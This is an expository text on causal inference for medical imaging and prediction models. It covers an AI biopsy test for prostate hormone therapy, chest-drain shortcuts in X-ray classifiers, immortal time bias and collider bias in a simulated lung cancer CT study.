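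Choosing among candidate models is harder when estimating treatment effects than in ordinary prediction, because the true effect for each patient is unknown. Doutreligne and Varoquaux (2025), in *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference*, simulated a treatment that prevents deaths among patients in poor health and does little for the rest. A random forest predicted the outcomes better than a linear model but estimated the treatment's effect worse. Few of the sickest patients were untreated, and among the sickest, the forest's errors differed between treated and untreated patients. An accuracy score averages over both groups, so it doesn't show this difference.

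They then compared ways of selecting a model in many simulations and three health datasets. Picking the model with the lowest squared prediction error worked worst. The best on average was the R-risk, which is the mean over patients of

[(y − q(x)) − (t − m(x)) δ(x)]²

where q(x) is the average outcome of patients with features x on either treatment, m(x) is the propensity score, and δ(x) is the effect that the candidate model predicts. In a trial with equal arms, m(x) is 0.5. If a model predicts a gain of 20 points for some kind of patient, then the treated patients of that kind should do 10 points better than their joint average and the untreated 10 points worse. The R-risk penalises the model when they don't.

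### A pathology model for hormone therapy

The best-documented image-based test of who benefits from a treatment comes from prostate cancer. Men who have radiotherapy for a tumour confined to the prostate often also get several months of hormone therapy, which can cause side effects such as hot flashes, bone loss and muscle loss. Most would never develop distant metastases even without it. In *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) used digitised biopsy slides from randomised trials to look for the men who need it.

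A network learned to recognise tissue patterns in 2.5 million small patches of slides from four trials, without any outcome data. A second model combined these patterns with clinical data to predict how much hormone therapy would reduce a man's risk of distant metastasis. It was trained on 2,024 men from two of the trials. All 974 men in one trial had hormone therapy, and none of the 1,050 in the other did. The two trials had randomised the length of hormone therapy and the dose of radiation, not whether men had hormone therapy, so any difference between the trials in patients or care could have been mistaken for an effect of the drugs.

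The validation does not have this weakness. After Spratt and colleagues fixed the model and its threshold, biostatisticians at Artera, the company behind the test, applied the model to a fifth trial, which had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Slides were available for 1,594 of its 1,974 patients, and median follow-up was 14.9 years. A badly trained model could have failed in this trial, but confounding in the training data could not have produced a false success, because treatment was randomized.

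| | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,594 men | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |
| 543 model-positive men | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| 1,051 model-negative men | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not prove that the effects differ, since the smaller effect may be poorly measured. The interaction test compares the two effects directly. The hazard ratio in model-positive men is 0.34/0.92 = 0.37 times that in model-negative men, with a range of roughly 0.18 to 0.78 based on the intervals in the table. In a preprint of the study, Spratt and colleagues report an interaction P value of 0.01.

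Among men who had radiotherapy alone, model-positive men developed metastases at 1.93 times the rate of model-negative men (1.24–2.98). Among men who also had hormone therapy, the ratio was 0.72 (0.39–1.34). A positive result therefore predicts a higher risk of metastasis only for men who don't have hormone therapy. Ordinary measures of risk, such as blood PSA level and tumour stage, were similar in model-positive and model-negative men, so the model detects something other than generally aggressive disease.

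The estimated benefit of 0.5 points for model-negative men is uncertain, because its interval runs from −2.8 to 3.7 and the upper end is close to the average benefit in the whole trial. The benefit also did not differ significantly between the groups for overall survival (P = 0.23) or for survival without metastasis (P = 0.31). Spratt and colleagues point out that 78% of the deaths were from causes other than prostate cancer, which would dilute any difference. Treatment reduced deaths from prostate cancer by 10.2 points in model-positive men and 1.2 points in the others, a pattern similar to that for metastasis.

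Related tests have since done well in other trials. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Digital Pathology Biomarker*, trained a model on six trials to predict who benefits from 28 months of hormone therapy instead of 4, and validated it on a seventh, with 1,192 men. Longer treatment reduced metastasis in the 785 model-positive men (hazard ratio 0.55, interval 0.41–0.73) but not detectably in the 407 model-negative men (1.06, 0.61–1.84), with an interaction P value of 0.04. The marker is also prognostic, since model-positive men had 2.35 times the rate of metastasis regardless of treatment. The interval for model-negative men again includes the trial's average hazard ratio of 0.64, so it remains uncertain whether they can safely skip the extra two years of treatment.

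A score built only to predict risk can also identify patients who benefit more from a treatment. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy* (Parker, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied such a score to 1,137 men with very high-risk cancer from two trials of abiraterone, an additional hormone drug. The drug raised five-year survival without metastasis from 62% to 81% in the 268 men with the highest scores, and from 82% to 84% in the other 869 (interaction P = 0.02). Kishan's count of warning signs showed no such interaction with hormone therapy after surgery. Researchers therefore need to test whether a prognostic factor also modifies each treatment's effect.

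Validating risk predictions is easier, but it does not show who benefits from treatment. *External validation of a digital pathology-based MMAI-derived prognostic biomarker* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that an Artera score predicted recurrence and metastasis better than standard criteria in a large British trial. The US FDA likewise describes Artera's commercial test as a source of ten-year risks to help with "prognostic risk-based decisions".

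Doctors in Australia are already using both kinds of result. *Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 200 men who discussed hormone therapy with their doctors before and after the test. Of the 74 who had first chosen hormone therapy, 52 decided against it after the test, while only 3 of the other 126 switched to it. The test predicted a benefit for 30 men, but 17 of them declined the drugs. Most of those who declined had a low predicted risk of metastasis, with a median of 2.5% over ten years, compared with 5.1% for those who accepted.

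This is a reasonable way to combine the two numbers. If the risks are for radiotherapy alone and the hazard ratio of 0.34 applies, hormone therapy would prevent metastasis in about 1.7 of every 100 men like those who declined it and about 3.4 of every 100 like those who accepted it. But the study had no control group, the company was a partner in it, and there are no results yet on metastasis or survival. *Advances in Precision Diagnostics and Personalized Therapeutics for Prostate Cancer* also warns that analyses of stored trial slides may not reflect how ordinary laboratories prepare and scan tissue.

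### Features that affect only the treatment

Suppose doctors are choosing between surgery and radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Patients often have to hold their arms above their heads during radiotherapy, so an old shoulder injury on the CT scan makes the team more likely to choose surgery. The injury has no effect on survival. The backdoor criterion allows a model to condition on the injury because it is not a descendant of treatment and is not on a backdoor path. However, conditioning on it only adds noise if the model includes every confounder, and makes the bias worse if one is missing.

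In this invented example, half the patients have the injury and half are fit, independently of each other, and nobody records fitness. Two-year survival is 80% for fit patients and 40% for unfit ones, whichever treatment they get. Among patients with the injury, surgeons operate on 90% of the fit and 70% of the unfit. Among patients without it, they operate on 30% of the fit and 10% of the unfit.

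| | Survival after surgery | Survival after radiotherapy | Apparent benefit of surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 64.0% | 56.0% | 8.0 points |
| Patients with the injury | 62.5% | 50.0% | 12.5 points |
| Patients without the injury | 70.0% | 57.5% | 12.5 points |

In this example, surgery has no effect, but it appears to help because fit patients have it more often. Comparing only patients with the same shoulder injury status increases this bias, because fitness then explains a larger share of the remaining differences in treatment. Patients who have the injury and still get radiotherapy must usually have had a strong reason to avoid surgery, and 75% of them are unfit.

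The general argument is easiest with linear equations. Let Z be the feature that affects only treatment, U the hidden confounder, T the treatment and Y the outcome:

T = aZ + bU + e
Y = τT + cU + f

The true effect is τ. Z, U and the noise terms e and f are independent, and Z and U each have variance 1. Call the variance of the treatment V, which is a² + b² plus the variance of e. A regression of Y on T alone estimates

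τ + bc / V

so the bias is bc/V. Adding Z to the regression removes from T the part that Z explains, and the remainder has variance V − a². The link between treatment and the hidden confounder is still b, because Z has nothing to do with U. The estimate becomes

τ + bc / (V − a²)

The numerator is the same and the denominator is smaller, so the bias grows by the factor V/(V − a²), or 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in treatment that Z explains. In the example, the injury explains 36% of this variation, so the bias grows from 8.0 to 8.0/(1 − 0.36) = 12.5, as in the table.

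If there is no hidden confounder, b is zero and both regressions give the right answer on average. But adjusting for the feature increases the variance of the estimate by the same factor, because it leaves less variation in treatment. In the example, the standard error would be 25% larger. If a feature nearly determined the treatment, adjusting for it would leave hardly any overlap.

Researchers can rarely be sure that a feature has no effect on the outcome. If Z also adds dZ to Y, leaving it out creates additional confounding, and the total bias becomes (bc + ad)/V. When both parts of the bias point the same way, including Z is better only if d is larger than abc/(V − a²). In the example, adjusting for the injury would reduce the bias only if patients with it had a survival rate more than 7.5 points higher than the others, for reasons unrelated to treatment. It can therefore be better to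 leave out a weak confounder that strongly affects treatment, although researchers can't check the condition directly because b and c belong to an unrecorded variable.

Neural networks are prone to this mistake. A network that estimates the propensity score learns whatever predicts treatment, and a shoulder injury predicts it very well. A high AUC for such a model therefore doesn't show that it adjusts well for confounding. The outcome model may use the injury too, because among patients who had surgery, those with the injury survive less often (62.5% against 70.0%). This happens because the injury made surgeons more willing to operate on unfit patients. Training on randomised data avoids both problems, since the injury then predicts neither the treatment nor the outcome.

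A feature that affects only the treatment is still useful for a usual-care forecast because it helps predict which treatment the patient will get. It can also help estimate the treatment effect if it is used as an instrument, meaning a source of variation in treatment that is unrelated to the patient's prospects. The estimate is the difference in survival between patients with and without the injury, divided by the difference in their surgery rates. In the example, both groups have 60% survival and their surgery rates are 80% and 20%, so the estimate is 0/0.6 = 0, which is correct even though fitness is hidden. The calculation fails if the injury is related to survival in any way other than through surgery, for instance because people with old injuries tend to be older.

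## Mediators and other features formed after treatment

Emphysema, uneven tumour density and an old shoulder injury all exist before the team chooses a treatment. A scan taken 12 weeks later also shows effects of the treatment, such as muscle loss or a smaller tumour. A model that estimates the effect of treatment should not condition on these later features, because treatment affects the outcome partly through them.

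### Total and direct effects

In this invented example, treatment shrinks a tumour by 2 cm, and each centimetre removed adds 0.4 years of life. Treatment also adds 0.2 years in some other way, perhaps by killing cancer cells elsewhere in the body. Let T be 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, M the tumour's diameter in centimetres on the follow-up scan, and Y survival in years:

M = 5 − 2T + e
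Y = 4 + 0.2T − 0.4M + f

The noise terms e and f are independent, and chance decides who gets treated. Putting the first equation into the second gives

Y = 2 + 1.0T − 0.4e + f

The total effect of treatment is therefore 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.0 year, the average gain per patient. The direct effect, which does not pass through tumour size, is 0.2 years.

A regression of survival on treatment alone estimates the total effect of treatment. Adding follow-up tumour size lowers the estimate to 0.2, the direct effect, because the regression now compares treated and untreated patients whose tumours ended up the same size, and the treatment works mostly by shrinking the tumour. If it worked only that way, the estimate would be zero. The direct effect can help a biologist understand how a drug works, but it doesn't help a doctor choose a treatment, because the doctor cannot hold the tumour at a fixed size.

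Choosing inputs by accuracy would lead a developer to include the follow-up scan, which is the wrong choice here. If e has a standard deviation of 1 cm and f of 0.3 years, the typical prediction error is 0.5 years without the scan and 0.3 years with it. If a network measures the tumour imprecisely, the estimated effect lies between the total and direct effects. It would be 0.6 if the measurement error had the same variance as e.

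There is a further problem if an unseen cause affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose aggressive tumours are larger at follow-up and also kill sooner by spreading. With U for aggressiveness, the equations become

M = 5 − 2T + U + e
Y = 4 + 0.2T − 0.4M − 0.4U + f

where U and e each have variance 1. The total effect is still 1.0. But tumour size is now a collider on the path treatment → tumour size ← aggressiveness → survival, so conditioning on it opens that path. Take two patients with a 5 cm tumour at follow-up, one treated and one not. That is the average size without treatment, but 2 cm above the average with it, and on average half of this excess comes from aggressiveness. The treated patient therefore has an aggressiveness of about 1 and loses 0.4 years because of it. The regression gives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so a treatment that adds a year of life seems to shorten it.

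Randomisation does not prevent either problem, because the tumour responds after treatment is assigned. Recording aggressiveness and adjusting for it would bring the estimate back to 0.2, but not to 1.0.

### How these features get into image datasets

An analyst can tell from a spreadsheet column headed "tumour size at 12 weeks" that the values may have been measured after treatment began. Images have no such heading, and a hospital's archive holds scans from before, during and after treatment. ChestX-ray14, a public collection of chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, has 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 per patient. Training on all of them means using many repeat images, some taken after treatment began.

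The best-known example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube, called a chest drain, into that space to let the air out. The drain is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a network can learn to detect it instead of the disease.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a radiologist's review of the errors made by a network trained on ChestX-ray14. The radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases the network missed had no chest drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. Of the pneumothorax cases, 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Doctors need to find the patients without a drain,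 since an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal and a treated one is usually harmless.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reported the same pattern in a second dataset, CheXpert, where the AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. Drains also distort comparisons between groups of patients. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than the other, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains.

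Newer networks still rely on chest drains to detect pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a standard network on CheXpert images chosen so that three quarters of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and three quarters of the others did not. They tested it on a small balanced set. The AUC was 0.995 for distinguishing patients with both a drain and a pneumothorax from patients with neither. It was only 0.23 for distinguishing patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, which means the network gave the higher score to the patient without the disease in about three pairs out of four. Adjusting the scores separately for patients with and without drains brought both AUCs to 0.73, so the network had also learned something about the disease.

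Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap. Their model, trained on both X-rays and medical text, had an AUC on ChestX-ray14 of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is weak evidence that the problem has shrunk, because they also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain, and a drain cannot help to tell patients apart in a group where everyone has one. Many of their drain labels also came from another network. Of five images they checked, three were labelled as having no drain but had one.

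Surgical clips and the traces of old operations cause a different error. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 screening mammograms from one American institution. Some of the women had a history of breast surgery, and others had a metal clip marking the site of an earlier biopsy.

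| | Neither | Prior surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 19,287 | 2,647 | 2,493 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Cancer-free women given the highest risk category | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Share of highest-category results that were cancer | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |

Cancer was about equally common in the three groups, but false alarms were more than twice as common after surgery or a biopsy. The tool found about 90% of cancers in every group when intermediate scores also counted as positive, though the two smaller groups had only 21 and 20 cancers. Women in the surgery group were eight years older on average, and women in both the surgery and biopsy groups had denser breasts, so the clips and scars may not explain all of the difference in false alarms.

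Traces of treatment are even more harmful in a study that estimates the effect of that treatment. If the image shows the drain, a network can predict who was treated, so every propensity score is close to 0 or 1 and the treated and untreated groups no longer overlap.

The simplest protection is to date every image and keep only the last one from before the treatment decision. Dates alone will miss some cases, because a patient transferred from another hospital may already have a drain in the first image. Someone also needs to check a sample of images for tubes, clips and scars. Whether to exclude these features depends on the purpose of the analysis. A hospital that only wants to count past pneumothorax cases in its archive can use a drain as a clue.

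### Patients must live long enough to have the scan

Researchers often ask whether patients whose tumours shrink on treatment live longer. A patient counts as a responder only if a follow-up scan shows the shrinkage, so every responder must have survived until that scan.

Suppose 1,000 patients start a treatment and 200 die before the 12-week scan. Of the 800 who have the scan, 400 have responded. Response has no effect on survival, and half of the responders and half of the non-responders die during the following year. If deaths are counted from the start of treatment, 200 of the 400 responders have died (50%), compared with 400 of the other 600 patients (67%), including the 200 who died before the scan. Responders appear to do better only because patients who died before the scan could not be classed as responders. Epidemiologists call the first 12 weeks immortal time for the responders,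 and the error immortal time bias.

Immortal time bias can be as large as the effect of a good drug. Yates, Parks and Dodd (2025), in *Quantifying Potential Immortal Time Bias in Observational Studies in Acute Severe Infection*, discuss a study of patients with a bacterial bloodstream infection, some of whom had a PET-CT scan to look for deep pockets of infection. A simple comparison gave a hazard ratio for death of 0.50 (95% interval 0.34–0.74) in favour of the scan. When the analysts counted each patient as unscanned until the day of the scan, the ratio was 1.00 (0.68–1.48). Yates and colleagues also used the timing of scans and deaths in that study to simulate a scan that has no effect, and the simple comparison gave a hazard ratio of 0.60.

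Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) draw the graph for this case in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*. Survival during the early weeks has arrows to both the patient's group and later survival, so it is a confounder. Starting follow-up later for the responders does not remove this confounding, because they still had to live long enough to respond.

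Restricting the dataset to patients who had both scans causes another form of the bias, as in the cohort of Yan and colleagues, where every patient had a second CT at about 12 weeks. Treatment and the patient's unrecorded frailty both affect survival until the second scan, so including only survivors conditions on a common effect of the two.

Suppose half the patients are frail. The other patients all reach the second scan, and 60% of them survive two years. Among frail patients, 80% reach the scan on immunotherapy plus chemotherapy, but only 50% do on immunotherapy alone. Of the frail patients who reach the scan, 20% survive two years on either treatment.

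| | Combination | Immunotherapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year survival, all patients | 38% | 35% |
| Two-year survival, patients who had the second scan | 42% | 47% |

The combination is better, but it looks worse in the restricted data because it kept more frail patients alive until the scan. Yang and colleagues point out that this bias disappears if the treatment has no effect on survival up to the second scan. The bias would therefore affect studies of treatments that improve survival over that period.

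### Landmarks and time zero

A landmark analysis is the usual way to correct the error in the responder comparison. The analyst picks a date, the landmark, and keeps only patients alive on that date. The analyst then groups them by whether they have responded by then and measures survival from that date on. In the example with 1,000 patients, a landmark at 12 weeks gives 50% deaths in both groups, which is correct. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival*, a study of a rare skin cancer, used landmarks at 7 and 13 weeks. It also used a model in which a patient's status changes on the day of response, which removes the need to choose a landmark.

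*Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* cites a review of national cancer database studies, which found that nearly 40% of the studies at risk of immortal time bias did not adjust for it.

In *Early Longitudinal Changes in Radiomic Tumor Heterogeneity Predict Progression-Free Survival*, Thompson, Whiting and colleagues (2026) measured how the texture of lung tumours changed between a CT scan before treatment and another two months later, in 23 patients from a trial of 120. They scored their models with the C-index, the proportion of patient pairs that a model ranks correctly by risk, where 0.5 is chance. The model that combined texture and clinical data scored 0.718 for the time until the cancer progressed and 0.648 for survival. In a landmark analysis, which restarted the clock at two months with the 17 patients still at risk, the scores fell to 0.639 and 0.529. With so few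 patients, some of this drop could be chance, but 0.529 for survival is hardly better than guessing.

Landmark analysis discards early deaths, and its result applies only to people who survive until the landmark. Yates and colleagues give an example from severe influenza, in which a simple comparison gave a hazard ratio of 0.52 for an antiviral drug and a time-dependent analysis gave 0.87. A landmark analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.39, even further from the time-dependent result, which they attribute to the loss of data. Landmark analysis also does not solve the frailty problem, since it keeps only survivors.

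*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting from the randomised trial that would answer the question, then imitating it with the records. In a trial, researchers confirm that the patient is eligible, assign the treatment and start follow-up at the same moment, called time zero. Information from after time zero must not decide who is in the study or which group they belong to. The paper cites a re-analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which a design with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56 (0.49–0.64), while a design that imitated a trial gave 1.12 (0.96–1.28), compatible with the result of the real trial.

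Sometimes the analyst cannot tell at time zero which group a patient belongs to. Hansford and colleagues give the example of comparing surgery within six months of diagnosis with no surgery in elderly patients with lung cancer. On the day of diagnosis, every patient who has not yet had surgery fits both plans. The analyst makes two copies of each patient, one for each plan, and follows each copy until the patient departs from its plan. The no-surgery copy drops out on the day of an operation, and the surgery copy drops out at six months if there has been no operation. A death in the second month without surgery then counts against both plans, instead of only against no surgery. Because patients who depart from a plan differ from those who keep to it, the analyst gives extra weight to the remaining copies that resemble the ones that dropped out. This weighting needs the same kind of confounder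 data as any other adjustment.

### When a later scan becomes the baseline

At 12 weeks, the team treating the lung cancer patient must decide whether to continue chemotherapy. Muscle loss was a mediator of the first treatment's effect, but it has already happened before this second decision. If the team tends to stop chemotherapy in patients who have lost a lot of muscle, and muscle loss shortens survival, then muscle loss confounds the effect of continuing chemotherapy, and a model that helps with this decision should include it.

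The question needs restating from the new date. The model now predicts

E[Y | do(t₂), t₁, x₁, x₂, alive at 12 weeks]

where t₁ is the first treatment, x₁ and x₂ are the two scans, t₂ is the treatment from week 12 onwards, and Y is survival counted from week 12. This says nothing about whether the first treatment was a good choice. A doctor who used it for that would be conditioning on a mediator again.

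The first treatment has to be among the inputs. Yang and colleagues explain that selecting people who survived to the new baseline links the first treatment to unseen causes of death, as in the frailty example. Adjusting for the first treatment, or studying only patients who had the same one, blocks that path.

Likewise, in the Shanghai osteosarcoma study, a scan taken after the second cycle would be a proper input to a model for deciding whether to give more cycles, but not to a model for choosing the treatment plan at diagnosis.

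Patients often reach several such decision points. Hansford and colleagues describe treating each one as a separate trial, with a patient entering every trial for which they are eligible at the time. This uses the data more efficiently than picking one date per patient. Within each trial, the analyst must still adjust for whatever influenced treatment at that date, including the latest scan.

### Treatment begun after the prediction

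Even if every input dates from before the decision, treatments that people in the training data start between prediction and the outcome can distort what a model learns about the outcome. In their commentary, Sperrin and colleagues call this treatment drop-in.

A model trained on such records predicts the risk under usual care, so a doctor who reads its output as the risk without treatment will underestimate how much the patient could benefit from treatment.

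One solution is to take the later treatment's effect from randomised trials, fix it in the model, and update each patient's treatment status on the day the treatment starts. Sperrin and colleagues discuss a study that did this for statins, which lower cholesterol. The method does not require a record of every confounder of the decision to prescribe, but it assumes that the trial effect also holds for the patients in the records. Checking the result is also partly circular, because nobody observes how treated patients would have fared untreated, and the researchers calculated those outcomes with the same assumed effect they had put into the model.

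It is a mistake to change a model's input to see what an intervention would do. People do this with lifestyle changes as well as with the medication entry in PREDICT. Sperrin and colleagues have heard of clinicians who enter a lower body mass index into a heart risk calculator to show a patient the benefit of losing weight.

### Predicting again at each visit

When a patient returns after starting treatment, the doctor will want a new prediction. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how to make the earlier and later predictions agree in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*. They used the records of 4 million people in the UK to predict the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. The inputs, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index, came from primary-care records and not from images, but a follow-up scan raises the same difficulty as a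 follow-up blood pressure reading.

Their example is Jane, a 65-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. Three months after starting blood pressure drugs, her reading is 120. They compared three models:

| Model | First visit, with drugs | First visit, without | Three months later, with drugs | Three months later, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction model | 17.68% | 15.32% | – | – |
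| Treatment offset | 12.79% | 17.25% | 11.05% | 14.96% |
| Unexposed mediator | 13.01% | 17.54% | 13.01% | 17.54% |

In the ordinary model, the drugs seem to raise Jane's risk, as they did for the woman in the PREDICT example. The treatment-offset model fixes the drugs' coefficient at an effect taken from trials, which gives a sensible answer at the first visit. At the second visit, it counts part of the benefit twice, because the fixed coefficient is the total effect, which already includes the effect of lowering blood pressure, and the lower reading then lowers the predicted risk again. The predicted risk without drugs also falls, from 17.25% to 14.96%, although Jane's blood pressure would presumably rise again if she stopped taking the drugs.

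The unexposed-mediator model replaces current blood pressure with the pressure the patient would have without the drugs. In practice this is the last reading before treatment began, so Jane's input stays at 140 and her predictions do not change. The model is as well calibrated as the treatment-offset model and ranks patients equally well. Leaving out blood pressure would also prevent double counting, but the loss of accuracy could be unacceptable.

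The method needs an untreated reading. More than a third of the people already taking the drugs when they entered the study had none, so Sperrin and colleagues had to estimate the missing readings. The method also becomes unwieldy when many treatments act through several mediators. For that case they propose a two-part model. An ordinary prediction model gives the risk at the first visit, and a causal part adjusts that risk for each later change in blood pressure, cholesterol or weight, using effects taken from published trials and reviews. The clinic has to keep the first visit's values permanently, because every later prediction starts from them.

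These models have had only limited testing. Sperrin and colleagues mostly checked predictions against outcomes they had adjusted using the same assumed drug effects, which is the circularity described in the earlier commentary. They also tried a method that avoids this, following only people who kept to one treatment plan and reweighting them to represent everyone. The two-part model then appeared miscalibrated. But a few people received most of the total weight, and estimates of the drugs' effects from the same data had the wrong sign, so it is unclear whether the model was at fault.

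With scans, the equivalent is to keep using the pre-treatment scan for as long as the patient is on that treatment. This is harder to defend for a tumour than for blood pressure, because the method assumes that the mediator would not have changed without treatment. Over three months, a person's untreated blood pressure stays roughly the same, but an untreated lung tumour grows. Its pre-treatment size soon understates the size it would have reached, so a model would also need an estimate of that growth.

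## Colliders, and features that are collider and confounder at once

Using only scans from before the treatment decision keeps mediators such as muscle loss out of a model, but the model can still include tumour size. Size is a collider in the lung cancer graph, so conditioning on it biases the estimated treatment effect, even though it precedes the treatment decision.

### How a shared effect links its causes

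In their 2019 lung study, van Amsterdam and colleagues explain the problem with an imaginary hospital that treats all the lung cancer patients of its region. One of its oncologists specialises in carcinoid tumours, a rare form that makes up about 1% of lung cancers, and everyone in the country with this form travels to see that specialist. Patients from the region make up 90% of the total. These invented counts fit the description:

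| | Living in the region | Living elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 900 | 10,000 |
| Of these, with a carcinoid tumour | 9 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Treated at the hospital | 900 | 100 |
| Of these, with a carcinoid tumour | 9 (1%) | 100 (100%) |

Patients come to this hospital either because they live nearby or because they have a carcinoid tumour. In the hospital's records, a distant address is therefore a near-perfect sign of a carcinoid tumour, although the risk is the same everywhere. Treatment at the hospital is the collider, and an analyst who uses only this hospital's records conditions on it. In a study of many hospitals, including treatment at this one as a regression input would have a similar effect.

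A collider can also make a model fit better. In *Through the lens of causal inference*, Chen, Cai and Taylor (2024) use measurements of 199 adults, in which the men were on average 13.3 cm taller than the women. Weight depends on both sex and height, and adding it to the regression reduced the estimated difference to 7.0 cm, because when a man and a woman weigh the same, the man tends to be short for a man and the woman tall for a woman. The regression explained 67% of the variation in height with weight and 55% without it. A developer who chose inputs by accuracy would have kept weight and underestimated the difference between the sexes by almost half.

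### The lung cancer simulation

The 2019 study set out this problem for neural networks that read medical images. Van Amsterdam and colleagues used real CT images but simulated each patient's treatment and survival, so they knew the true effect. With F for fitness, A for the tumour's aggressiveness, H for uneven density (heterogeneity), S for tumour size, T for treatment and Y for survival, the simulation is:

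S = A − F + noise
log-odds of T = 1: F − 0.5 + noise
Y = T − H − 2A − 0.5 + noise

F and A are independent, each with variance 0.5, and H has variance 1. Fitter patients get the more intensive treatment (T = 1) more often. The noise terms are small, and the noise in the treatment equation allows for patients with strong preferences. Y is a continuous score in arbitrary units, and treatment adds exactly 1 to it for every patient.

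The images came from LIDC, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. Up to four radiologists had outlined each of the 2,609 nodules, or suspicious spots. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cut the scans into slices through the nodules and measured each nodule's area and the variance of brightness inside its outline. This gave 5,015 slices for training and 1,528 for validation. They then simulated 3,000 patients for training and 1,000 for validation, and gave each patient the slice whose nodule came closest to the simulated size and density.

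Emphysema is not part of the simulation, so the only backdoor path is the one through fitness, size and aggressiveness, which the collider blocks. Comparing treated with untreated patients therefore gives the right answer as long as the analyst ignores size. (The published article misprints the path that conditioning on size opens. It should run from treatment to fitness, then to aggressiveness, then to survival.)

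### Why the treatment looks half as good

Among patients whose tumours all have size s, A = s + F if we ignore the small noise term. Substituting this into the survival equation gives

Y = T − H − 2s − 2F − 0.5

Among patients with equal tumours, the fitter ones now die sooner, and they are also the ones who get the treatment more often.

The size of the bias follows from the equations. They give the treatment to about 39% of patients (the article says about half), so its variance V is 0.39 × 0.61 = 0.238. The covariance c between fitness and treatment is 0.106. A regression that includes size finds that treated patients have a higher aggressiveness than untreated patients with equal tumours, by

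0.5c / (V − c²) = 0.053 / 0.227 = 0.23

Each unit of aggressiveness lowers survival by 2 units, so the treated patients lose 0.47 units of survival, and the estimated effect is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 instead of 1.

This figure assumes perfect measurement of size. In their regressions, van Amsterdam and colleagues blurred size and density by about as much as a network misreads them from an image, and an imperfect measurement opens the path only partly. Their results on the validation patients, with the average squared error of the survival predictions, were:

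| Model | Inputs | Error | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Treatment | 2.74 | 1.02 |
| Regression | Treatment, size, density | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| Regression | Treatment, density | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary network | Treatment, image | 1.83 | 0.66 |
| Corrected network | Treatment, image without size | 2.23 | 1.02 |

The ordinary network had the same bias as a regression that includes size, although it was not explicitly trained to measure size. The bias was worse in an earlier preprint, *Controlling for Biasing Signals in Images for Prognostic Models* (van Amsterdam and Eijkemans, 2019), where fitness influenced treatment about 1.8 times as strongly. The preprint reports effects of 0.42 for the regression and 0.41 for the ordinary network.

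The biased models also have lower errors than the unbiased ones, and would even if treatment were assigned at random. In that case, by the simulation's equations, a regression with exact measurements of size and density would have an error of about 1.1, compared with 2.0 without size, because size is strongly related to aggressiveness. But the biased model gets the difference between treatments wrong. A patient who would accept the side effects only for a gain of at least 0.8 would refuse the treatment based on the biased estimate and accept it based on the true one.

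### A network that sets tumour size aside

A network's representation has no column for tumour size that one could delete, so van Amsterdam and colleagues made one. The last layer of their network has six units, each of which turns the image into one number, and the network predicts survival from these six numbers and the treatment by ordinary linear regression. Training minimises the sum of three quantities:

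- The average squared error of the survival predictions.
- The average squared difference between the first unit and the tumour size measured from the radiologists' outlines. This makes the first unit a measurement of size.
- A penalty if the other five units also carry information about size. For every batch of 40 patients, the program predicts size from these five units by linear regression, and also predicts it by guessing the average. The penalty is the amount by which the regression beats the guess. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the regression gives 0.7, the penalty is 0.3.

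After training, the researchers fixed the network, dropped the first unit and fitted a new regression of survival on the treatment and the other five units. The estimated effect was 1.02. The error was 2.23, compared with 2.74 without the image and 1.99 for a regression that used density but not size. The network therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement available from density. The estimated effect also changed little under some measurement errors. It was 0.99 when the simulation used the nodule's diameter but the network received its volume, and 1.02 in the reverse case.

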